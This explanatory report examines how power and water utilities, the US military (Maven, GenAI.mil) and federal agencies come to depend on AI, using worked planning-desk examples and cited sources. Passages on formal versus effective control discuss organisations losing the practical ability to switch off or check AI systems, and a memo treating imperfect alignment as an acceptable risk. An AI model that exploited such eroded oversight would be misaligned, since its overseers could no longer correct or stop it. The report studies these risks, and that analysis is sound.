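# Gradual dependence on AI in critical infrastructure, military command and public institutions, and why it can go unnoticed

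## What AI systems do in control rooms, military headquarters and government offices

Power and water companies, armed forces and government departments have long used computers to monitor equipment, plan work and keep records. Many now also use artificial intelligence (AI), a loose name for software that forecasts, recognises objects, recommends or writes, usually after learning patterns from data. An organisation has become dependent on this software if it could no longer lose it and still restore the work to the level it needs in the time it has. This can happen gradually, without anyone deciding on it, as one team adopts a useful tool, others follow and the older way of working falls out of use. Most of the people a breakdown would harm, such as households on a water network or claimants waiting for a benefit, have no say in which tools are used.

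How much an organisation stands to lose turns partly on what the software does and what it leaves to the staff.

### Kinds of system

A predictive model uses past records to estimate something unknown. For example, a model trained on several years of electricity demand and weather data can estimate tomorrow's demand from the weather forecast. Anomaly detection often uses the same technique. The model estimates what a sensor should read, and the software raises an alert when the actual reading differs too much. Armed forces also want to forecast supplies. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), the US Defense Logistics Agency plans to predict shortages of parts, some of which take two to five years to reach the troops.

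An optimiser looks for the best plan within a set of limits. Grid operators use one to decide which power stations run. In the simplest version, the software sets each station's output so that the total cost is as low as possible, the outputs add up to expected demand, and no station exceeds its maximum. If expected demand is 900 megawatts, and station A can generate up to 600 megawatts at $20 per megawatt-hour and station B up to 500 at $50, the cheapest plan takes 600 megawatts from A and 300 from B. The demand figure usually comes from a predictive model, so an error in the forecast becomes an error in the plan. If demand turns out to be 960 megawatts, the plan is 60 short, but the shortfall doesn't show in the plan itself, which is still the cheapest way to supply 900.

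Large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, work mainly with text. They have learned from a vast body of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word, and they repeat this step to produce a summary, an answer or a draft. The result reads fluently whether or not it is right. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes such output as "convincing but not always correct".

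An agent is a language model that can use other software. The model reads the task and writes a command, such as a database search or an instruction to fill in a form. Ordinary software carries out the command and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, until the task is done. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, described two agents in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. One, which his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. The other cut a reporting process for the World Cup task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The only source for both figures is Hetrick, whose team built the tools.

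The label "AI" is a poor guide to what these systems do. Grid operators ran optimisers long before anyone sold them as AI. In the United States, federal bodies now write "super intelligence" for the same technologies under a presidential order, and the Pentagon renamed its AI office accordingly in November 2026, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports. The new name does not mean that the software has become more capable.

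### Decision support and automation

Decision support is software that ranks, summarises, predicts or recommends while a person formally decides. A fully automated system acts by itself. For example, a protective relay on a power line trips a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second of a fault, because no human could react in time. The operator learns of it afterwards.

The connection between the software and the equipment determines whether a system supports a decision or automates it. A water-demand forecast on a screen is decision support. If engineers feed that forecast directly into the pump controls, the company has automated the decision without changing the model. The same shift can happen just as easily when an agent that used to fill in forms for an official to submit starts submitting them itself.

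When an official formally approves an AI system's recommendation, it counts as decision support whether the official went through the evidence or read only two lines of summary.

### Control rooms

During a night shift at a water company, a predictive model might estimate the town's demand for each hour of the next day. The operator corrects the estimate for anything that may be missing from the data, such as a public holiday or a main under repair. An optimiser then proposes a pumping schedule that fills the reservoirs while electricity is cheap. The operator checks that no reservoir will run too low and accepts or changes the schedule. The control system may then run the pumps by itself.

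At three in the morning, a water utility's anomaly detector flags unusually high flow into one district. The cause could be a burst main, a faulty meter or a factory filling a tank. The operator checks nearby pressure readings and decides to send out a crew. If the crew finds a burst, the operator decides which valves to close, and therefore which streets lose water. Grid operators monitor power and voltage instead and often have less time, but they divide the work with software in much the same way.

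In HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*, security analyst Anna Corsaro writes that utilities use AI to balance load and spot anomalies on the grid, emergency call centres use it to sort incoming reports, and industrial plants use it to anticipate equipment failures. She also believes that adoption is outpacing operators' and regulators' understanding. But she names no utility and gives no count of sites, so her account is an expert's impression and doesn't show how widespread adoption is.

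AI use in control rooms is also harder to count than AI use in the Pentagon, which can add up the log-ins to a single portal. Many companies and public bodies supply power and water, and each buys its own software. Vendors often build forecasting and alarm functions into larger control packages, so an operator may work with a machine-learning model every day even though the company never bought a product called AI. A useful survey would have to ask about particular decisions, such as who or what sets the pump schedule and what happens to that schedule when the forecast fails to arrive.

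### Military headquarters

The software company Palantir develops the Maven Smart System for the US military. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to detect, tag and track objects in images from surveillance aircraft and satellites, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to link its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network.) Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the system now combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps.

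An analyst starts with the imagery and reports collected for an area, which Maven puts on one display. Image-recognition models mark objects of possible interest, and the analyst has to judge whether the marks are right. According to a BBC report republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, language models, including Claude until the Pentagon removed it in 2026, then take in the data for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials often use the technology to compile one-page briefs, which they send up the chain of command, though this detail comes from a single source who had watched Palantir demonstrate the system. A commander then reads the page and decides whether to act, ask for more or drop the matter. Users can identify a target, weigh possible responses and follow the outcome without leaving Maven, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

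By this description, Maven is a decision-support system. A former senior defence official drew the same distinction, telling DefenseScoop that having the platform come up with targets and pass them to humans for review is fundamentally different from doing the targeting on it. The official thought that doing the targeting on the platform was possible in theory, now that Maven's standing in the Pentagon is rising.

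It is unclear how thorough the human review is. Terrill reports that defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 21 an hour. Many analysts worked at the same time, so this rate does not show how long each spent on a target, and neither Terrill nor the BBC gives that time. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether reviewers looked at the imagery afresh or quickly read the summary. Officials also say that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 20,000 people, each reading 300 pages a day, though quite possibly nobody read most of this material before.

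Official figures show how widely the US military has adopted Maven. Palantir's contract of May 2024 initially covered five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. By March 2026 every combatant command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that in September a Pentagon official said it had more than 100,000 users. The Marine Corps counted some 5,500 users in a single month last summer, and has opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves, under a licence that took effect on 1 October.

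Terrill notes that the Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. These replacements are more telling than the number of people who use Maven, because they raise the question of what those people would go back to if it were unavailable. The Pentagon has also ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it its own funding line in the defence budget.

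### Government offices

Most office uses involve language models. For example, an official who must rule on an appeal against the refusal of a benefit uploads the 140-page file and asks for a summary. The model returns one page with the dates, the grounds of the appeal and the medical evidence. Her job is to check that page against the file, especially for omissions. A search tool then finds rules that may apply, and she decides whether they fit the case. Finally, the model drafts a letter with a decision and reasons, which she edits and signs. The ruling is formally hers, but the summary influenced which facts she saw first, and if she asked for the draft before making up her mind, the model also proposed an outcome.

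Pentagon officials have spoken of using AI to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Stanley told a conference that the department is also trying out AI for routine contract language, about 90 percent of which is standard. The Army's use of Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that draws on approved procedures, is closer to a ruling on an individual. MeriTalk reports that a recruiter can ask it which waiver an applicant needs, a question that might otherwise go to a more experienced colleague.

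Much of the Pentagon's office work with AI runs through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 for military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. It began with Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August 2026. All three are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon says it intends ChatGPT for uses including planning, policy, logistics and administration. In June, the portal also took over GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents.

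Use of GenAI.mil, the Department of War's generative AI portal, grew quickly. About 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before the launch. Two months after the launch, the portal had passed one million unique users, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that an official put the number at more than 1.2 million in April, and by late June the total was over 1.6 million, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, or CDAO (2026). Staff had by then deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, though that total does not show how many are still in use.

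These figures count everyone who has used the portal at all, and officials contradict one another on how often people use it. In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Three months later James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil and that roughly half a million did so nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total since the portal opened. Unless the two officials were counting different things, one of them was wrong. Mazol's half a million is the most useful number for judging reliance because it counts habitual users, not people who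 tried the portal once, but he gave it as an estimate.

Some 2026 figures on AI use in civilian government come from Anthropic, which supplies Claude. It says that around 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, that weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February, and that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. Business Today (2026) reports these claims but warns that nobody has independently verified them, and it gives the growth rates without the starting numbers. Anthropic also cites a four-week pilot in Utah in which 71 percent of participants reported saving at least 20 hours. The participants were 34 software developers, so the result is weak evidence about officials who decide cases. Because the developers worked in ten state agencies, this one small trial could add ten to a count of organisations.

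## What dependence is, and how it differs from use and trust

An organisation depends on an AI system for a given function if, without the system, it could not restore that function to the level it needs, within the time it can tolerate and with the resources it can call on. The Pentagon's user counts don't show which parts of its work would stop without AI.

### Function, level, time and resources

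A function is a piece of work whose result somebody needs, such as issuing tomorrow's pumping schedule or ruling on benefit appeals. A council might depend on AI to sort its incoming post but not to pay its staff, so it makes little sense to ask whether the council as a whole is dependent. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* (2022) also starts from particular services, and tells banks and insurers to identify those whose disruption could endanger the firm, its policyholders or the financial system. Internal work matters if a service to users outside the firm cannot go ahead without it, as when a trade needs clearance from the risk department.

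The level is how much work the organisation must get done, and how well. It is usually lower than normal output. Mid Sussex District Council, an English local authority, sets a minimum acceptable level of service during a disruption. Quality matters because, as the Prudential Regulation Authority points out, carrying on can do more harm than stopping, for example when a firm can no longer vouch for its data.

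The time is how long the organisation can go without that level before the harm becomes unacceptable. The US standards agency NIST, in its contingency planning guide for federal computer systems, calls this the maximum tolerable downtime and sets it separately for each process. In its made-up example, the limit is 72 hours for processing invoices and 36 for answering inquiries. A grid operator balancing supply and demand may have minutes. British regulators also want banks' limits to hold at peak times. By the same logic, a water company should set its limit with a heatwave in mind.

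Resources are the people, procedures, equipment, premises and information that could carry on the work. They count only if the organisation can bring them into use before the time runs out. Resources therefore include a planner who retired last year and still answers the phone, but not a recruit who needs a year's training.

An organisation is dependent on an AI system if it could not cope with losing it, however unlikely that loss is. A data-centre fire, a contract dispute or a government ban could each take the system away, but the organisation is dependent even if none of these ever happens. Banks must similarly set their limits on the assumption that a disruption will occur, whatever its cause.

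A weakness of the definition is that somebody has to choose the level and the time. A manager could report no dependence simply by declaring that a tenth of normal output is enough. The Prudential Regulation Authority limits this freedom by requiring a bank to set the threshold at the point where further disruption would endanger the firm or, in the most serious cases, the country's financial stability. A similar rule for a water company would start from how long households can go without water.

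### A planning desk

Suppose a grid company has a team that writes switching plans. Each plan lists, in order, the switches that engineers must open and close so that a crew can work safely on part of the network. Ten planners used to write four plans a day each, or 40 in all. Then the company bought an AI system to draft the plans. Over the next few years, the company did not replace planners who left, and it scheduled more work on the network because the team could now keep up. Today four planners produce 60 plans a day.

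If the system becomes unavailable, the planners can still each write four plans a day by hand, so the desk produces 16, or 27 percent of its load. If lack of practice has slowed them to three quarters of their old speed, the desk produces 12.

| Planners | Plans required per day | Plans per day without AI | Share of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, at full speed | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Ten, at full speed | 60 | 40 | 67% |
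| Four, at full speed | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Four, at full speed | 60 | 16 | 27% |
| Four, at three quarters speed | 60 | 12 | 20% |

Suppose also that the company will have to cancel essential repairs unless it gets back to at least half its load within two days. Ten planners could manage that even at the new volume, but four cannot, even though they have lost none of their skill. The desk has become dependent simply because it has fewer planners and more work. Any deskilling, the loss of skill through lack of practice, would increase the shortfall.

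The company could not easily go back to planning by hand. It would need 15 planners to write 60 plans a day, which is more planners than it ever had. Even if the six who left all returned at once, the desk would write only 40 plans a day. During an outage, the backlog grows by 44 plans a day, reaching 220 after five days. When the AI returns, the desk has no spare capacity to clear the backlog because its normal output only just matches the new work.

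Changing the required level can also reverse the result. If only 15 of the 60 plans were urgent and the rest could wait, four planners at full speed could complete 16, and the desk would not be dependent. If loss of skill slowed them to three quarters speed, they could complete only 12, and the desk would be dependent.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) describes a similar risk at a financial firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions. The firm can manage without the assistant as long as its contact centre has enough staff to take all the calls, but the assistant's success makes it tempting to cut staff. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, another 2026 paper, argues more generally that firms replacing people with AI may keep up their output while losing the capacity to recover from a failure. Neither paper measures how often this happens.

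Organisations change more than their staff numbers when they adopt AI. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that removing an AI system seldom restores the earlier conditions, partly because organisations have adapted their workflows and performance targets to it. The evidence for this is thin. One of his examples is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, and he acknowledges that there is no verified account of how the tool affected the company's hiring afterwards.

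### Use, trust and reliance

Some researchers define dependence by routine use. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners and treated dependence as the integration of a technology into everyday practice because it is useful, efficient or necessary. Most of what the participants described fitted this definition. Language models had become part of their routine, though they generally still checked the output. But the survey did not test how well they could work without the tools. A programmer who uses a model every day and would be only slightly slower without it is dependent under the survey's definition, but not under the one used here. A utility that opened its storm-recovery software only twice a year would count as dependent here if it could not restore power in time without it.

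*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how individuals use chatbots, comes closer to a removal test. Under its criteria, heavy or wide-ranging use is not dependency if the person still functions independently and other resources remain available. These criteria mostly concern emotional dependence, so they apply only partly to organisations.

Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance means acting on its output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that someone may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having assessed its advice. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that trust guides people's intention to rely on a system, but that they also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. At the planning desk, each planner now handles 15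 plans in an eight-hour day and has 32 minutes for each, down from two hours, so a planner who doubts the AI's drafts may still sign most of them.

Reliance becomes overreliance when people accept wrong output or delegate work they should not. This can happen without dependence. A programmer may accept insecure code from an assistant even though she could easily have written a safe version herself. Dependence does not require overreliance either, since the planning desk would still depend on its AI even if its planners caught every error.

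A better system does not remove the problem either. Shelby argues that a firm can have an AI system that is accurate, fair, well documented and properly overseen, and still have no way to continue operating if the provider fails. Accuracy tests measure the system's output, not how much work the staff could do without it.

### Supplier dependence and functional dependence

Suppose the company that supplies the planning desk's AI goes bankrupt. If a rival's system could take over within two days, the desk would carry on much as before. If the rival's system needed six months of testing first, the grid company would have a supplier dependence, meaning that it relies on one company or model but could use another AI system instead. It could remove this dependence by keeping a second system tested and ready.

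The second system wouldn't help if a regulator banned AI-drafted switching plans, or if the desk lost its connection to the data centres that run both systems. The desk has a functional dependence on AI, meaning that it needs some AI system, whoever supplies it, to reach its required output. Only a way of working without AI relieves this dependence.

Shelby sorts AI systems by how an organisation could manage without them. A system is "substitutable" if the organisation could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method soon enough, and "irreducible" if there is no workable alternative. The non-AI method can itself be automated. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The bank can return to the old rules engine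 if it has kept it running, but not if it has scrapped it and has no equivalent. Whether the Pentagon could return to the older systems that Maven replaced likewise depends on whether it has kept them or has an equivalent.

For important services, however, Shelby puts substitutable and degradable systems in the same tier and gives the same advice for both, which is to rehearse the fallback. This obscures an important difference. With two AI suppliers and four planners, the planning desk would count as substitutable and could survive one supplier's bankruptcy, but it would still fall to 16 plans a day if it lost both systems.

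### Formal control and effective control

The head of the planning desk has the authority to switch off the AI on any morning. This is formal control, the recorded authority to approve, override or switch off a system. Effective control is the practical ability to judge, override or switch off the system with consequences the organization can bear. Here, switching it off would leave the desk 44 plans short each day.

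Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They therefore ask whether delegation remains reversible in practice. They don't think this loss of control is inevitable, since separate fallback systems and retained expertise can make it easier to switch the system off. Their argument is conceptual and does not measure how far any organisation has lost control in this way.

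How much disruption is acceptable depends on the reason for switching the AI off. A manager who knew that its plans could electrocute a repair crew would readily give up 44 plans a day. If the same manager had only a vague suspicion that the plans had become less reliable, they might well leave the system on. Dependence is therefore most likely to weaken control when the evidence of a fault is still uncertain, which is often when an early decision would do the most good.

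Control can also weaken because people lack the time or ability to judge a system's output. If a proper check of a switching plan takes 45 minutes, checking 15 plans takes more than 11 hours. Planners without that much time would be signing plans they could not have fully checked. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) makes a related point about people who remain formally "in the loop" while their practical capacity to supervise or contest a system changes. Control can weaken in this way even where the system could be switched off with little disruption, so a good fallback does not guarantee good supervision.

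### Satellite navigation, electricity and an everyday tool

The same technology can create dependence in one place and not in another. In April 2024, two Finnair flights from Helsinki to Tartu, in Estonia, turned back on successive nights because GPS interference prevented them from landing. Airports generally have several systems to guide an approach, but a Finnair spokesperson told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Tartu was one of the few with no alternative to GPS. Finnair suspended the route from 29 April so the airport could introduce an alternative.

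Other flights coped with GPS interference. Finnair said that it did not normally affect the airline's routes or safety because aircraft carry alternative systems (DW, *Russia accused of GPS jamming after aircraft disrupted*, 2024). Estonian Air Navigation Services (2024) said that, apart from the two Finnair flights, interference had not caused any flight in Estonian airspace to turn back or any scheduled flight to be cancelled. *Flying blind* (2024), by the consultancy London Economics, examined GPS disruption at two major US airports and found that delays, diversions and cancellations stayed close to the annual average, though these figures do not measure any extra work for pilots and controllers.

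At Tartu, the function was landing Finnair's scheduled flights under the airline's procedures, and an alternative was needed that same night. Preparing one took about a month, even though much of the equipment was already there. Pilots had been able to navigate by ground-based radio stations above three kilometres since March, but Estonian Air Navigation Services still had to confirm that the signals were good enough at lower altitudes and add the method to its procedures. Flights resumed on 2 June, according to Visit Tartu's *Finnair resumes flights to Tartu*, once pilots could make some of the approaches without GPS.

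Electricity is a clearer case of dependence, because hardly any modern organisation could restore its work without it. Changing to another electricity company doesn't help when the local power lines are down. An organisation can depend on electricity without always depending on the grid. A hospital with generators and two days' fuel does not depend on the grid during a one-night power cut, but it does during a week-long one unless it can get more fuel. It depends on electricity in both cases, and training surgeons to work without it would not be a sensible remedy.

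At the other extreme, suppose every official in a department uses a chatbot each day to tidy up meeting minutes. Without it, each of them would spend another ten minutes on the job, and the minutes would still go out on time. The department does not depend on the chatbot, even though everyone there uses it habitually and may like it very much.

### When dependence is reasonable

Accepting dependence in return for a better service is often reasonable. Over 250 working days, the old planning desk would have written 10,000 plans. With AI, and allowing for ten days a year without it, the new desk writes 14,560 with fewer than half the planners. Keeping six more planners in reserve would cost six salaries and still leave the desk 20 plans a day short during an outage. If the delayed plans can wait, the company may reasonably decide that the reserve isn't worth the money.

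De Souza Santos and colleagues describe dependence as "not inherently problematic", and *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* rejects maximum human independence as a goal. It proposes "governable dependence", which people can observe, which suits their role and which preserves the abilities their work still requires. An official who no longer formats her own letters has lost little, but if she must hear appeals against an AI system's recommendations, she needs to be able to reach a decision without those recommendations. The paper does not specify which abilities each role requires, and that is likely to be the hardest part to settle.

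Averages can mislead, however. The ten days without AI might fall during a storm, when a missing switching plan could keep a hospital waiting for power. Extra plans in calmer weeks would not make up for that. This is a good reason for the British rule that banks must ignore probability when deciding how much disruption they can tolerate, though they can still use it to guide spending on prevention. But a large loss from an outage does not prove that dependence was a mistake. According to a UK government press release, a 24-hour satellite-navigation outage would cost £1.4 billion, but a fair assessment would also count what the country gains every day the signals work.

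Dependence becomes dangerous when the stakes are high, there is no fallback, and the people responsible don't know either of these things. Tartu had no fallback, but the stakes were modest because passengers lost only one route for about a month. A hospital has far more to lose in a power cut, so it keeps generators. Managers who know what they could lose can pay for an alternative or explicitly accept the risk, as Shelby recommends for systems without an alternative.

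Organisations may not know that they depend on a system. According to a UK government report, reliance on satellite navigation grew over decades because users assumed that the signals would always be there. London Economics, summarising its *The Economic Impact on the UK of a Disruption to GNSS* (2023), says that many critical sectors depend on these signals, often "without their explicit knowledge". At the planning desk, the emergency plan might still require staff to write switching plans by hand, as they did when the desk had ten people. Shelby calls a fallback of this kind "fictional". The managers who approved it may think they have accepted a few hours' delay, but the desk would lose almost three quarters of its output.

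## How optional use becomes dependence

The planning desk became dependent through a series of small decisions, such as not replacing a planner who had left. Real organisations seem to become dependent in much the same way. They try an AI tool, permit it for official work and then make it the usual way of doing a task. Managers come to expect staff to use it. Finally, they set staffing, deadlines and workloads according to what people can do with AI, and by then the organisation may no longer be able to do without it. The evidence is good for the early steps but patchy for the last one. It comes from several agencies, nearly all American, and does not follow any single function through every step.

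### Trial and permission

A trial often starts when a purchasing office finds a low price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central buyer, arranged for federal agencies to have ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA 2025). Six days later it announced a $1 offer for Claude, open to all three branches of government (GSA 2025). Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing service, said agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that by May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to AI tools. At this stage an agency can stop with little loss because its staff still work in the old way.

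Security and data officials then decide what information staff may put into the system. Once staff are allowed to use the tool on real files, they soon start storing work in it. The version of Grok on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers lasting projects and reusable "playbooks", which the Pentagon says can help preserve institutional knowledge, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. An office that keeps its know-how in those playbooks has to copy it elsewhere before it can stop using Grok.

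Permission to use an AI tool and an order to use it sometimes come together. Most staff at the Department of War received both on the same day, when GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told every member to log in, learn the tool and build it into their work "immediately", Joint Base San Antonio reported.

### Default and expectation

A tool becomes the default when the people in charge of a process build it in, so that working without it takes extra effort. Barclay Butler, chief operating officer of the US Food and Drug Administration, wants to "build AI into the things that people do every day", according to MeriTalk's *FDA, GSA Spotlight How AI is Reshaping Modernization Efforts*. He cited a drug application reviewer who said AI took six minutes to find material that would have taken three months to analyse. The two times are not directly comparable,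 because finding material is only part of analysing it.

Hegseth went further in the strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He told the department to rebuild its processes as they would have been designed if today's AI had existed at the time. According to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026), a task force is already reworking procedures in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division. This may save the units a great deal of time, but a process designed around AI from the start may have no manual version to go back to.

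Individual managers can turn default AI use into an expectation. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who had given staff an "edict" in or before September. They couldn't enter the official's office with work they hadn't run through AI at least once. Part of the aim was to make the team learn a new skill. Staff could comply by writing a draft themselves and asking the AI to check it, so the rule doesn't necessarily stop them practising. But the official no longer sees any work done entirely without AI, and so has none to compare with the AI-assisted work.

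Hegseth's memo uses funding to create an expectation that whole institutions will use AI. Officials are to decide which AI tools to keep funding mainly by how much people use them and how much they help the mission. Exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems face a review of their resources. A commander who wanted to practise without AI might therefore hesitate, although an exercise that used it all week and switched it off for a day would presumably pass. The memo records what Hegseth ordered, but it does not show whether any exercise has lost money as a result.

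### Staffing, deadlines and volume

Senior managers and budget holders make the last set of decisions. These can reduce the wage bill or increase output, but they are the hardest to undo because replacement staff may need years of training. James Wolff, chief information officer of the US National Nuclear Security Administration, said AI would probably let his organisation reduce the number of people supporting its mission, and that he would "absolutely do that". FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce* reports this as a plan and gives no count of jobs cut.

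In other agencies, the staff cuts came first. The federal workforce has shrunk by nearly 265,000 since January 2025, and officials are now looking to AI to fill gaps. Allen Samuel, an IT official at GSA, said AI "could help offset workforce reductions". In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). These agencies have already lost some of the people who could check the system or take over from it.

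But staff cuts do not always lead to more use of AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff cuts at the Internal Revenue Service threaten the agency's ability to benefit from AI. In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said he had not yet seen technology replace anyone's entire job.

The idea that AI use leads to shorter deadlines and higher volume is mostly an inference. If reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration can find material in minutes, their managers could shorten the timetable or assign each reviewer more applications, but Butler described neither change. Hegseth did order monthly reports on how quickly priority AI projects complete their operational cycles, which makes speed a target. Once other offices have planned their work around a shorter deadline, it is hard to lengthen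 again because they would all have to agree.

### Savings and reduced hiring

Managers can cut hiring before AI has saved any work. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* describes how this might happen. AI produces plausible output, managers conclude that it has replaced the skill behind such output, and they hold back on hiring. Fewer newcomers then learn the work. The paper draws mainly on research about software, and one trial it cites shows how managers could come to overestimate AI. In 2025 the research group METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools on large projects they knew well, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Models have improved greatly since, so the figure is probably out of date. Still, a manager who had cut hiring based on those programmers' reports would have been relying on a time saving that had not happened.

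Reduced hiring is also harder to see than layoffs. The nuclear agency uses AI for some of its emergency operations, and the Energy Department said the AI takes the place of the "large team" that the development work would otherwise require. A count of lost jobs would not include a team that was never hired, and the agency has no former team members to call back.

### Introductory prices

When a tool costs $1, agencies lose the usual reason to ask whether it is worth having. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the real costs come later, when staff have built habits and projects around the tool and the agency has less bargaining power. She said in a webinar that she "would weep" if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her projects. US procurement rules warn buyers about sellers who price below cost to win a first contract.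 Tillipman advised agencies to negotiate later terms, and secure the ability to leave, while the offers lasted.

Usage-based charges have now replaced the offers for ChatGPT and Claude. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* gives the Claude and Gemini terms as of 27 October 2026.

| Model | Introductory price | End of offer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
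| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | Charges by use at a 50% discount, for 27 months |
| Claude | $1 per user | 31 October 2026, after an extension | Charges by use at a 40% discount |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | 15 November 2026 | Not announced |

The new ChatGPT and Claude deals require no minimum spending, so an agency can cut back without breaking a contract, which makes leaving easier than Tillipman's warning might suggest. But the agency now pays for every token (a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes), so it pays more when staff submit longer files or an AI agent takes extra steps. A former Pentagon official argues in FedScoop's *The government is buying AI by the token. It should buy results* that suppliers earn more from heavier use under such contracts, regardless of what the agency gets out of it.

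Federal agencies now have a financial reason to use less AI. ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire* reports that Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, expects a "significant slowdown" in federal AI use over the next eight to ten months. He says that limits on daily tokens, already common at some companies, are arriving in government. If his forecast is right, agencies will find out which uses were optional. An agency that gives up AI summaries of emails to save money did not depend on them, but one that keeps paying for AI to sort its casework may be dependent or may simply think the price is fair.

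### Bundled features and workflows built around one model

Sometimes the supplier introduces the AI. A software company can add an AI summary to a case-management system in a routine update, and staff can start relying on it without their employer ever trialling it. It is unclear how often this happens in public bodies. Claude is a partial example, as Vincent reports that it had become deeply intertwined with the systems of major defence vendors and of the military itself before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic.

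Staff then learn which instructions work with the model they have and where it tends to go wrong, and engineers test the surrounding software with it. This makes it harder to switch to another model. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has called the department's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. In his memo, Hegseth requires systems with parts that outside companies can replace, and asks for new models within 30 days of their public release.

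These measures make a team less dependent on any one supplier but may make it more dependent on AI itself, because a team that can always switch to another model has less reason to keep a way of working without AI.

### Competition in tempo

The risk that an enemy will adopt AI first gives armed forces a further reason to adopt it quickly. In his memo, Hegseth treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. The memo also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and it lists testing and certification as obstacles. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer has rejected calls to slow AI development as "unilateral disarmament". Fear of a rival can thus weaken checks before adoption and later discourage a return to slower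 methods.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that once operations run by AI set the pace, an organisation needs still more AI just to keep up. They offer no measurements, but a hypothetical contracts office illustrates the reasoning. Its staff draft 10 contracts a week and its lawyers can check 12. With AI, the staff draft 30, and unchecked contracts pile up at 18 a week. The office could limit drafting to 12 a week, hire until it has two and a half times as many lawyers, check less carefully or give the lawyers an AI system too.

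Suppose it chooses the last of these and the lawyers now clear all 30 contracts. The second AI system has made the first one harder to remove. Switching off the lawyers' system alone would bring back the backlog of 18 a week. Switching off both would return the office to 10 contracts, too few if the departments it serves have come to rely on 30.

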